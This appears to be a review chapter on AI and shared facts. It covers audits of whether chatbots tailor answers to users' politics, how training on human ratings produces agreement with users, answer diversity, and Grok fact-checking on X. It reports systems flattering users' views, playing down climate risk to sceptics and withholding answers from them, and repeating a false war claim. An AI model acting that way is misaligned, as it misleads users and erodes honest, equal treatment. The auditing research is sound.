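*The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports a survey of 21 people conducted between July and December 2025: nine AI researchers and engineers, three journalists or members of civil society groups, three industry executives, two policymakers and four others. On a scale from 1 (not a threat) to 7 (severe threat), they rated deepfake video 6.4 on average, AI-generated text 6.1, cloned voices 5.9 and AI-generated images 5.8. Nineteen of the 21 put election interference by deepfake video among their three most urgent risks.

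Some respondents were nevertheless more worried about text. They argued that a fake video is a single event that journalists can debunk, while a flood of machine-written comments can make an opinion look far more popular than it is. That concern bears directly on common ground because it is about what people think others believe. A few respondents used "epistemic fragmentation" in a different sense, to mean a state in which people give up on the possibility of truth.

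With so few respondents, small differences between the averages mean very little. The ratings for video and text differ by a total of about six scale points across all 21 people. The sample also leans towards concern, because people who study a threat for a living know more about it than most but are unlikely to think it trivial. Loth and colleagues first approached people who had written highly cited papers on deepfakes and fake news, conference speakers, and people working in online safety and AI policy, then used snowball sampling, in which early participants help to find later ones.

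The respondents were less sure about remedies. Public education in judging media scored highest at 4.8, followed by watermarks and other proof of origin at 4.2, regulation at 4.1, enforcement by platforms at 3.5, and software that detects AI-made content at 3.4. Loth and colleagues conclude that experts favour proof of origin and regulation, but these averages put education first and no remedy far above the middle of the scale. The low score for detection is probably the most informative result, because several respondents work on detection and have no obvious reason to disparage its tools.

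### Agreeing on limits for advanced AI

Shared facts might matter most for dealing with the danger from AI itself. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that controlling advanced systems depends on whether people and institutions can assess what the systems do, recognise dangerous processes, and act while intervention still works. Governments and companies that disagree about whether a system is dangerous are unlikely to agree on a limit for it. Agreement alone isn't enough, because a company that halts work could find that its rivals carry on. It needs some confidence that they have drawn the same conclusion and will act on it.

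Coordination is harder when the danger is gradual. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could lose control bit by bit, without any disaster, as institutions hand over more decisions to AI. Unlike a tsunami, a slow transfer of authority offers no moment to sound a siren, so many people might privately notice it and each wait for a sign that others had noticed too.

Even full agreement about the danger might not produce a limit, just as it didn't for the Magdeburg groups that knew only a range for the threshold. If experts agreed that AI becomes uncontrollable at some level of capability but couldn't say which, governments would be in much the same position, and each could tell itself that one more step was probably safe.

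Rivals may also fail to coordinate when they know all the relevant facts. Suppose two companies both know that a new system is dangerous, but each would rather release it than let the other release it alone. This is the problem of Hume's farmers, and more information about the system won't solve it.

Deeply divided societies have also managed common dangers. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the World Health Organization's successful campaign to eradicate smallpox. In 1963 they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The two superpowers disagreed about much else, including each other's intentions, but agreed that vaccines worked and fallout was harmful.

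These successes suggest that rivals don't need a broadly shared picture of the world, but they don't show that rivals can do without shared facts. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the parties couldn't agree on inspections, whereas each could detect most other tests from a distance. The parties needed only narrow common ground, but it had to include whether the other side was complying. A limit on AI development would need a comparable way to verify compliance, perhaps a property of a rival's computing facilities that outsiders could measure themselves.

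## Audits of whether AI systems tell different people different things

Outsiders can measure whether an AI system gives different people different facts by posing as several users and comparing the replies. But if two users ask the same question and get different answers, the system may have adapted to who they are, or the answers may differ by chance, since each reply involves some randomness.

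An auditor can separate the effect of a user's identity from chance variation by asking the same question, word for word, on behalf of many invented users and repeatedly on behalf of one. Suppose similarity is scored from 0 to 1, and the answers given to one invented user, Ana, average 0.90 when compared with one another and 0.86 when compared with those given to another, Ben. Chance then accounts for 0.10 of the shortfall from perfect similarity between Ana's and Ben's answers, and identity for 0.04. Without the repeats, the auditor would have attributed the full 0.14 to identity.

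Audits that keep the wording of questions fixed also miss differences caused by phrasing. People with different politics often phrase their questions differently, and they would get different answers even from a system that knew nothing else about them. These audits therefore measure how a system responds to the person, but not how much the answers two real neighbours get would differ.

### Five facts for 100 personas

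*ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) audited 25 models in November 2025 for factual consistency, the degree to which a system gives different users the same facts in reply to the same question. The researchers took 100 personas from an Nvidia dataset of invented people designed to resemble the US population, with details such as age, sex, education and occupation. They added each description to questions on 15 topics, including vaccine safety, the Mexican border and the trade deficit, and asked for five facts.

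This came to 37,500 queries, far too many to compare by hand. A program therefore converted each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If u and v are the lists for two answers, their cosine similarity is

(u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line is the length of u times the length of v, with each list treated as an arrow. The result measures how closely the arrows point in the same direction. It is 1 if their directions match and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the arrows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8. A model's score is the average similarity over pairs of personas and topics.

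Scores ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4, with a mean of 0.86. Gemini was an outlier, as the next-lowest score was 0.79. Two answers about housing costs will resemble each other even if they share no facts, because both are about housing, so a score of 0.86 doesn't mean that two users get 86% of the same facts. Banyas and colleagues use the mean as the benchmark for models to beat, but beating it shows only that a model is more consistent than average, which may not be consistent enough.

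Answers were most consistent on the US trade deficit (0.92), for which government agencies publish standard monthly figures. They were least consistent on housing costs (0.82), where answers can draw on many regions, periods and indicators. Political controversy did not predict consistency well, since crime rates among illegal immigrants ranked second most consistent and abortion access ranked third least consistent. Having a good official statistic may improve consistency more than having an uncontroversial subject.

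As a control, Banyas and colleagues asked each model about the health effects of genetically modified food 100 times on behalf of one persona. In 20 of the 25 models, answers to different personas were less alike than repeated answers to the same one. If personas made no difference and the models were independent, at least 20 models would show this pattern about one time in 500.

They also compared just the names in the answers, such as those of agencies and scientific bodies, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of names two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. If one answer mentions the Food and Drug Administration and the World Health Organization, and another mentions the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency, their similarity is 1/3. By this measure, only 14 of the 25 models were less consistent across personas, and chance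 alone would produce a count at least that high about one time in three. So personas seem to change what an answer emphasises more than which authorities it cites. But the control covered only one persona and one topic, so it can't show how much of the variation on the other 14 topics was due to chance.

Some of the tailoring was harmless, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave young users a simpler account of border security that compared border documents to a library card. Qwen3-Max began some answers on the same topic with enforcement and others with geography. The personas who got enforcement averaged 39 years old, while those who got geography averaged 21 and were more often female. Banyas and colleagues infer that the model associates age and sex with political views about the border. Qwen3-Max may just have been simplifying for younger users, as Claude did, though that wouldn't explain the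 difference by sex.

These scores don't measure truth, so a model that told everyone the same falsehood would score almost perfectly. Cosine similarity can also miss contradictions, because two sentences that differ only by the word "not" may have very similar embeddings. And a low score doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was told something false. On the causes of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, one answer from a Qwen model stressed that Arab leaders had rejected the United Nations partition plan, while another stressed that Jewish and Arab nationalists both sought self-determination in the same territory. Both statements are accurate, but people who read different answers would start an argument from different premises.

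Embeddings also mix changes of substance with changes of style. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) therefore recruited 5,760 people to judge how similar pairs of chatbot answers were in meaning, leaving aside superficial wording. Cen and colleagues had collected the answers before the 2024 US presidential election for an earlier study, in which embeddings suggested that adding a line such as "I am a Democrat" could change an answer substantially. The main contribution of Emmenegger and colleagues is a statistical method for getting precise estimates from few human ratings. They point out that someone must still decide how different two answers have to be before it matters, and that reasonable people will disagree about this.

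### When the user's politics come out in conversation

Few people begin a chat by listing their age, occupation and marital status, so the scripted users in Timoneda's (2026) *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* reveal their politics in a more ordinary way. The design follows experiments in which researchers send employers identical job applications under different names and count who gets called back, with the scripted users in place of the applicants. Timoneda registered the main analyses before collecting the data.

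Each user sends seven messages before asking about the issue directly. In the abortion conversations, users greet the chatbot, mention that they are deciding how to vote, give their views in three messages, summarize their position and say thanks. The strongly conservative user says that life starts at conception and that abortion is murder. The strongly liberal one says that the decision belongs to a woman and her doctor. Neither names a party. Both then ask "So should abortion be legal?" and press twice for a direct answer. Finally, they ask the system to place them on a scale from conservative to liberal. Each system's placements followed the users' assigned politics, so the systems had evidently detected the cues.

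Timoneda tested 25 kinds of conversation across five topics. Abortion, Catalan independence and climate change each had five kinds of user, ranging from strongly on one side to strongly on the other. The question of whether pineapple belongs on pizza had three, and the question of whether Nazism was evil had two, one sympathetic to the Nazis and one neutral. Every topic also had a user who revealed nothing. Timoneda ran each kind of conversation 50 times with each of six systems, for a total of 7,500. The repeats show how much a system's answers vary by chance.

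Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, classified the answers and scored those that took a position from 0 to 10. Both were also among the systems tested, but the main results held with either judge alone. The judges agreed on 93.9% of classifications, and 78% of scores were within one point of a human coder's.

Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if the system gave no view of its own, even if it described both sides at length. This matters because an average score can hide who gets an answer. Suppose one system refuses everyone, a second gives everyone a compromise answer that scores 5, and a third gives liberals an answer that scores 10 and conservatives one that scores 0. If an auditor scores refusals as 5, all three systems average 5 and look equally moderate.

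On abortion, where 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases, the six systems behaved very differently.

| System | Answers refused | Average position when it took one, from lowest to highest across kinds of user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
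| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | moderate overall |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | none |

GPT-5.5 told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and gave strongly conservative users something closer to a compromise. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else. Some of those positions were liberal and others conservative, so Claude treated users unequally mainly in whether it took a position at all.

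The figures for systems that mostly refused rest on few answers, only 65 for Claude and 122 for Grok. In one test, Timoneda scored every refusal at whichever end of the scale would most weaken the pattern of accommodation. On abortion, accommodation still appeared only in GPT-5.5, while on Catalan independence it still appeared in both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek.

A refusal could also come too late to keep a system neutral. DeepSeek and Mistral declined about three-quarters of the direct questions, but they had already replied to the user's opening statements, and those replies leaned toward the user's views. By the last statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones.

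The same system could also treat two contested topics differently. Claude refused to answer on Catalan independence 96% of the time, without favouring either side. DeepSeek, which was very reticent about abortion, answered most users on Catalan independence and accommodated them.

Whether abortion should be legal is a question of values, so two users who hear different opinions about it haven't necessarily heard different facts. The questions about climate change test factual common ground more directly, because users asked whether humans are the main cause and whether the threat is serious. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral averaged above 9.8 for both the strongest sceptics and the strongest believers. Gemma kept to the consensus whenever it took a position, but it took none in nearly half of its answers to sceptics.

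Grok was the exception, averaging 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing and 6.78 with strong sceptics. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause climate change but played down the danger, and about a quarter sided with the sceptic outright. Pressing Grok for a direct answer moved its answers back towards the consensus, so a sceptic who stopped after one question would have got a worse account than one who persisted.

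All six systems condemned Nazism to both kinds of user. Timoneda describes five systems as holding firm on settled questions, which is fair if it refers to the positions they took. But if the aim is for everyone to get the facts, the description is too generous to Gemma, because most of the users it left without an answer on climate were those who doubted the facts.

### How training on human ratings produces accommodation

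All six systems shifted towards the user's view of pineapple on pizza. Claude's answers averaged 4.5 for users who hated it and 8.2 for users who loved it, and Grok's shifted much more. The systems that withheld opinions on abortion were therefore capable of following a user's opinion. Timoneda concludes that developers add political restraint, and the way they train assistants suggests why they need to add it.

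A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it replies to "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" and not with another question. Next, the model writes several answers to each question, typically four to nine, and human raters rank them. The developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those rankings. They then adjust the main model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores.

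A model can learn to agree with whoever is asking without anyone intending it. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the person asking, so the reward model scores those answers higher. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two equally good answers 55% of the time. If developers train the main model hard enough on the reward model's score, it will agree far more than 55% of the time, because agreeing almost always scores slightly better. The score is meant to measure the quality of an answer, but past a certain point, training the model to raise it makes answers worse.

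The tendency to agree with users applies to any subject on which they reveal a view. Developers restrain it on some subjects through written rules for raters, hidden instructions to the model, and filters. Timoneda thinks they weigh three risks. People can quote a direct answer on abortion as the company's own opinion. An agreeable answer avoids that but looks like manipulation if users compare their answers, and a refusal is unhelpful. Developers have little reason to interfere with answers about pizza, which carry none of these risks, and a firm answer on Nazism is easy to defend.

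The theory explains why systems differ most on contested topics, but it doesn't predict which developer will choose what, except where a company has announced its aims. It also suggests that accommodation is likely to persist where it can't be seen in a single conversation. Critics can spot a partisan answer or constant refusals in one conversation and complain about them. But a conservative user who gets an answer from Claude can't know that her liberal neighbour got none. This is epistemic fragmentation in the narrow sense, and users can discover it only by comparing conversations, as an auditor does.

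### Language, memory, release and country

Whether a chatbot answers a question can depend on the user's language. Urman and Makhortykh, whose results Timoneda reports, found that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. These figures may not apply to Google's current assistant, but the gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance. If two cousins in Riga had asked Bard the same question about Putin, one in Russian and the other in English, only one of them might have received an answer to discuss. Walker and Timoneda also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave significantly different answers on abortion in Polish than in Swedish.

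Stored information about a user can affect conversations long after she provided it. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) told ChatGPT that one user held typical Republican views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, and that another held typical Democratic views. They did this through custom instructions, which a user writes in the settings, and through memory, in which ChatGPT saves notes from earlier chats. A third, neutral user had no stored views. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats.

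The researchers repeated the statements ten times, but ChatGPT did not save the views to memory. They had to discuss each topic with it instead. ChatGPT kept arguing against the Republican persona's views on vaccines and diversity programmes, so the researchers finally told it to remember those views.

ChatGPT gave every persona nearly the same answer about how climate change affects the world. But when asked for the world's three biggest problems, it put climate change first for the neutral user and for the Democrat, whether the Democrat's persona was set up through stored memories or custom instructions. For the Republican with stored memories, environmental problems came third. For the Republican with custom instructions, the list was geopolitical conflict, economic inequality and disruptive technology, with no environmental problems. When that same Republican persona asked how to improve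 the world, ChatGPT's advice was to secure borders and support church programmes.

The study is small, and the researchers did not repeat questions to measure how much of this was chance. By their measure of shared words, the two Republican versions had less in common (0.23 on average) than the Republican and Democrat with stored memories (0.24). The evidence for tailoring is therefore the content of the answers, which fits the personas' politics on several questions, rather than the similarity scores. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu suggest that ordinary text prediction may contribute, because stored views make related words more likely to appear in a reply. If so, accommodation could occur even without training on human ratings.

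An audit can also go out of date when a company releases a new model. In February 2026, Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3, which accommodated both sides. When it took a position, it averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. By July, Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives, but its answers to strongly liberal users averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often they had pressed. With refusals scored as 5, the two releases averaged 5.10 and 4.72 overall, so an auditor looking only at those averages would have seen little change.

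xAI, the company behind Grok, has presented it as an alternative to assistants it considers too progressive, and the change fits that aim. But the transcripts can't show whether the company intended it. Nobody can rerun the comparison either, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

There is much less evidence about whether a developer's country matters. China requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bars content that endangers national unity, so a Chinese company may have more to lose from some political answers than a French or American one. However, Timoneda tested only one Chinese system, DeepSeek, and one French system, Mistral, so the effect of country can't be separated from that of company. Both systems matched GPT-5.5 on climate change. DeepSeek also discussed Catalan independence freely, but the Chinese rule is presumably meant to protect only China's unity.

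In *ConsistencyAI*, models from Chinese developers scored between 0.79 and 0.88, within the American range of 0.67 to 0.91. But Banyas and colleagues asked their questions only in English, and mainly about American affairs. A better test would cover topics on which the developers' governments have strong views, such as Taiwan, and include several companies from each country.

### Less variety than a web search

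Other researchers worry that AI systems give everyone answers that are too similar. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested 27 models on 155 topics, many of them specific to one of 12 countries. They put each topic into 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay about it. They extracted about 70 million claims from the 1.7 million responses and grouped claims that meant the same thing.

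A simple count of different claims would treat one that appears once like one that appears in every answer. Wright and colleagues instead used a measure from ecology, where researchers count species. If pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i, the diversity is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If a model's answers contain four claims equally often, D is 4. If one claim makes up 70% of the total and the other three make up 10% each, D is about 2.6, because most readers will keep seeing the same claim. The researchers also adjusted for how completely they had sampled each model, since rare claims need more samples to appear.

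Researchers compared AI models' answers with the top 40 pages from a Google search on each topic. Every model's answers were less diverse than the search results. Even GPT-5, the most varied model, fell short by at least 18.7%, according to Digital Trends. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results were so varied that the researchers couldn't sample them as completely as the models' answers.

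Newer models generally gave more diverse answers than those of three years earlier, though larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones. Letting a model fetch web pages before answering also increased diversity, but more for topics about the United States than for topics about some other countries, whose sources were less varied.

On topics specific to one country, the models' knowledge from training matched the English Wikipedia better than the local-language version. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answers could therefore still divide people in that country, because its users would learn a different version of their history from people who read about it in their own language.

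The comparison measures how much variety is available, not how much people take in. Few people read 40 web pages, and someone who reads only the first result may see a single author's view. Less variety can also help common ground. If Ana and Ben each read two or three of the 40 pages, they may have no pages in common, but two chatbot answers drawn from a small set of claims are likely to overlap.

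How much harm narrow answers do depends on the question. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, point out that an answer can be correct yet narrow. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but when the researchers asked leading models for a proof ten times, they got only Euclid's. When they asked for something about a famous physicist 100 times, the models named about 6% of those on a Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. A mathematics student would benefit from seeing other proofs, but someone who asks whether a tsunami warning is in force needs the same answer as everybody else. Repeating the same few claims does the most harm when one of them is wrong, because the mistake then becomes a correlated error.

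### How uniform answers can still bend

Wright and colleagues found that AI systems repeat themselves a lot, and Timoneda found that they tell liberals and conservatives different things. Both can be true, because a system can produce a narrow range of claims overall and still give different ones to different audiences. Wright and colleagues varied the prompts and pooled everything a model produced, without giving it a user to adapt to, while Timoneda kept the question fixed and varied the user.

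Suppose an assistant draws on ten equally common claims about gun control, giving five to liberal users and the other five to conservative users. A web search turns up 40 equally common claims, which both groups see in the same proportions. A liberal and a conservative who use the assistant see no claims in common, while those who search draw on the same 40. Yet the pooled diversity is 10 for the assistant and 40 for the search, which makes the assistant look four times as uniform.

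The diversity measure can separate these two effects. When the groups of users are the same size, total diversity equals the diversity within a typical group multiplied by the effective number of separate audiences. The total is 5 × 2 = 10 for the assistant and 40 × 1 = 40 for the search. Wright and colleagues measured this total. An audit of identity tests for the second factor, which stays at 1 when a system gives everyone the same mixture of claims, however small that mixture is.

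No system in these audits divided its users so completely over facts. Most changed their answers to suit the user mainly on contested questions. These are a small part of what people ask, so an average over many topics will look uniform even if the answers on a few depend heavily on the user. Systems can also give users the same facts but different judgments about them. ChatGPT listed much the same effects of climate change for everyone but ranked the problem differently for different users. If Ana and Ben had been two of those users, they could go to a meeting about a sea wall with the same facts about rising water and still disagree about whether it should be the top priority, without either knowing that the assistant had given them different rankings.

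## How people use AI systems to settle factual disputes in public

About half of American adults use chatbots, but few get their news from them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. In it, 49% said they used chatbots, compared with 33% who said in 2024 that they had ever used one, and 24% used them every day. The most common purpose was searching for information (42%), while 20% asked for medical advice and 13% got news. More people read AI summaries above search results (60%) than used chatbots.

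The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide within a year, though only 1% of people call AI their main source. The wider survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Much of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette notes that use wasn't rising in the UK and the US.

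People on the far left (16%) and far right (15%) are more likely than others to use chatbots for news. Only 20% of the public trusts news from chatbots, but 44% of chatbot users do. A third of the people who get news from chatbots also use them to judge it, by asking whether a source is reliable.

### The case for a converging medium

Some writers hope that chatbots will bring people's pictures of the world closer together. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews distinguishes diverging media, which give people more varied accounts of reality, from converging media, which make those accounts more alike. The printing press was a diverging medium because it spread Protestant ideas across Europe and let scholars compare contradictory texts side by side. Social media is another because it gives each user a separate feed. Matthews provisionally classifies language models as converging.

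Developers train their models on very similar text, so the models tend to describe the same event in the same way. Matthews gives the example of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot dead in her car in Minneapolis. X users asked Grok, a chatbot made by one of Elon Musk's companies, whether she had been trying to run the agent over, and Grok replied that she hadn't. Many conservatives in the thread disliked this answer. According to Matthews, Claude, GPT and Gemini responded similarly.

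Matthews also argues that a chatbot is one central system, which treats everyone much the same until they give it some context. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds a commercial reason. AI companies build first for businesses, and lawyers, bankers and consultants need accurate answers, whereas social media rewards posts that hold attention. This is plausible, but applies most directly to the subjects those customers pay for. Complaints from a law firm about invented court cases, for example, give a developer little reason to improve what its model tells voters about crime.

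The philosopher Dan Williams, whom Matthews quotes, says social media "democratised" information and language models "technocratise" it by spreading experts' views. Williams thinks people may accept expert opinion more easily from a chatbot than from an expert, who can seem condescending.

John Burn-Murdoch tried to measure the effect for the Financial Times in March 2026. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that he used data from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a critical post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, quotes his results at length. Every chatbot he tested nudged people away from extreme positions, Grok towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism, which are more common among people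 who post on social media than in the general population.

Chatbots can also pull people apart if they draw users towards different positions. Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 5 on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right). Ana's chatbot pulls her a quarter of the way towards 4, and Ben's pulls him a quarter of the way towards 6, so they end up half a point apart. If Ana had started at 2 and Ben at 8, the same chatbots would have moved them to 2.5 and 7.5, shrinking the gap from 6 points to 5. If both had used Ana's chatbot, the gap would have shrunk to 4.5.

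### Three-network television

Matthews compares language models with American television news from the 1950s to the 1990s. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinnertime showed one of three network newscasts. With so few competitors, none had much to gain by being different, and all three relied heavily on official sources. Matthews credits this arrangement with giving the country a broadly shared reality.

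Matthews also warns that the consensus was "inherently limited and slanted". In 1961, CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation. A few years later, Matthews adds, Smith could say the same things without trouble. The networks could change their position, but until they did, millions of people shared a picture of events that left out something important.

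Chatbots don't yet have that kind of reach, as the Reuters Institute's 1% figure shows. Matthews doesn't discuss another difference, which is that someone who watched the evening news in 1965 could safely assume that most of the neighbours had seen it too. The networks therefore came much closer to creating common knowledge than chatbots that give everyone the same facts in private, which create only mutual knowledge.

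AI companies also may not behave like the three networks. Matthews points out that in a market with dozens of channels, being different is profitable. Pew's survey lists seven chatbots, and xAI already presents Grok as an alternative to its rivals.

### Objections to the convergence claim

From Arse to Elbow argues that Burn-Murdoch has the history wrong. Polarisation between Democrats and Republicans began to rise in the 1970s, long before social media, and early printing presses were expensive and quickly brought under state control. On this view, who owns a medium matters more than the technology. The blog also objects that the survey data accentuated differences between the parties, which would make ordinary Americans look more extreme than they are and chatbots more moderate by comparison. That could well exaggerate the nudge towards the centre, but it wouldn't explain why chatbots reject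 the claim that vaccines cause autism.

The blog also objects that language models express conventional wisdom, which is sometimes wrong. Some opinions that now seem fringe will turn out to be right. Matthews gives the same warning about television.

Language Log cites reports of "AI psychosis", in which chatbots appear to encourage a user's delusions, as evidence to the contrary. Matthews says sycophancy is his biggest worry too, but he suspects that it produces delusions only in a minority of users who have given the system a great deal of context. Answers can shift more mildly with much less context, as GPT-5.5's did on abortion in Timoneda's audit. On climate change, however, most systems in that audit gave sceptics and believers the same account, as Matthews would predict.

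Similar training data doesn't guarantee similar answers either, because a developer can later change how a model responds. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) asked several chatbots about conspiracy theories. Most countered the theories with facts, but Grok-2 Mini's "Fun Mode" made jokes, presented both sides and played down concerns about conspiracy theories. These models are out of date, but any company could make the same choice. A central system can make answers uniform, although it lets one owner change them for everybody at once.

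### Asking Grok in front of other people

On X, users can bring an AI system into an argument by tagging its account, and everyone in the thread can read the reply. "Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after it joined the site's conversations in March 2025, according to Indicator. Perplexity, an AI search company, ran a similar account.

These exchanges are a favourable test of the convergence claim, because a bare "is this true?" contains little information about the person asking. Some context is still available, though. Users also ask Grok to mock them based on their own posts, so it can evidently use those posts when asked.

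Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and colleagues have conducted the largest study of these requests. From February to September 2025, people writing in English asked Grok or Perplexity to check a fact 1,555,275 times, according to the study's latest version, as reported in *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). An earlier version, *@Grok Is This True?*, gave a slightly higher count and found that such requests made up 7.6% of everything people asked the two bots.

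To test accuracy, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. That difference is fewer than three posts, so Grok did about as well as another fact-checker would have. The earlier version of the study used only 100 posts and found Grok clearly behind, matching a fact-checker 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time.

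The low agreement among the professionals matters as much as Grok's score. They disagreed about two in five posts, presumably because many of the posts people argue about are vague, partly true, or a mix of fact and opinion. Replacing Grok with a panel of experts wouldn't by itself give both sides of such an argument a shared verdict.

The two bots also disagreed often. When both rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called the post true and the other false. In the remaining third, they differed less sharply. Wack and Warren found much more agreement when they gave Perplexity's model a sample of posts that Grok had judged in early 2026. Perplexity's model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These figures don't contradict the earlier ones, because they leave out claims Perplexity couldn't resolve and come from newer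 models. Language models seem to agree much more on claims that have a clear answer than on other claims.

AI systems can also agree on a falsehood. In June 2025, during the conflict between Israel and Iran, a claim spread that flight-tracking data showed China sending military aid to Iran by cargo plane. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked 11 leading chatbots about the claim six days after it first appeared, and six repeated it as fact. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X also said it was true, so a user who checked one against the other would have become more confident in the false claim.

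Wars are hard for these systems because people want answers before reliable reports exist. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verdicts during that war. The following March, X reported its two busiest days ever after American and Israeli strikes on Iran. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* described similar failures then.

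### Who sees the reply

A public reply can create common knowledge that a private chat can't. Suppose Ana and Ben are arguing under a post about a flood barrier, and Ana asks Grok in the thread whether the post is true. Ben can read the reply, and if he responds to it, Ana knows that he has read it. Anyone following the argument can see this too. If Ana had asked in a private chat, Ben would have to take her word for the answer, and he might suspect that she had coaxed the chatbot into giving it.

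But few people see most of these replies. In a random sample of 169,137 exchanges between March and May 2025, the median reply appeared on screen 44 times and received no likes, reposts or replies (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, *Asking Grok*, 2026). Ana, Ben and a few onlookers will see Grok's answer, but everyone else who reads the original post won't know that it replied.

Some replies reach a large audience. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik et al., 2026) collected 182,707 public threads involving Grok. Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes, and people's replies averaged 54.5. Since the median reply in the other sample had no likes, a small number of popular replies must account for much of Grok's average. Within the same thread, Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer responses than people's. This is a problem for common ground because if nobody responds to Grok's verdict, Ana can't tell whether Ben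 accepted it, rejected it or never saw it.

X has another correction system, Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes on misleading posts and the site displays a note once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. A note appears beneath the post, so it is a much better public signal than a reply deep in a thread. Few of the posts that people ask Grok about get one. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 4.9% of these posts had a note, displayed or not. Wack and Warren studied 29,294 posts that users had asked about in January and February 2026 and found a displayed note on 3.3%.

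The notes that do appear come late. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok typically answered within a minute, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. If Grok gets a post wrong, people may argue about the post for hours before a note appears.

Community Notes also never displays a note confirming that a post is true. Yet when Grok gave a clear verdict on a queried post, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. For a true post that people doubt, Grok's little-seen reply may be the only confirmation on the site. These replies are often hard to check, because only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, which doesn't help readers who distrust Grok but would trust a source it linked to.

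### Jokes, insults and questions without a factual answer

Many people who ask Grok for a verdict don't want one, and some tag it to mock the person they are arguing with. Wack and Warren used Claude to classify 47,899 requests, and it labelled 24.4% as rhetorical or containing no question. Bobek and colleagues classed 9.9% of all prompts as humour, and Renault and colleagues excluded roughly 5% of answers as humorous. The three studies counted different things, so they don't show that mockery has increased. Leaving out the insincere requests barely changed Wack and Warren's results, with the share of posts judged true rising from 51.4% to 53.2%.

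When someone mockingly asks an AI system to fact-check another person, the answer is still public, and bystanders may learn something from it. The person being mocked will probably be less willing to accept the answer because it first came across as an insult.

Other users ask Grok to settle questions that facts alone cannot answer. Migliarini and colleagues describe a user who asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates Grok would choose on competence, capacity and credibility. Grok picked Peter Obi by "a narrow edge". Accurate sources can establish each candidate's record, but voters will weigh the records differently. If people come to see Grok as taking sides on such questions, they have a reason to discount the facts it reports.

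### Choosing a friendly referee

People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both bots answered on X, so the site's mix of users can't explain the difference.

So far, Grok's ratings haven't been especially favourable to the Republicans who prefer it. Users of both parties were more likely to query posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. This is good evidence for Matthews's view, since two companies' systems leaned the same way regardless of which party their users favoured.

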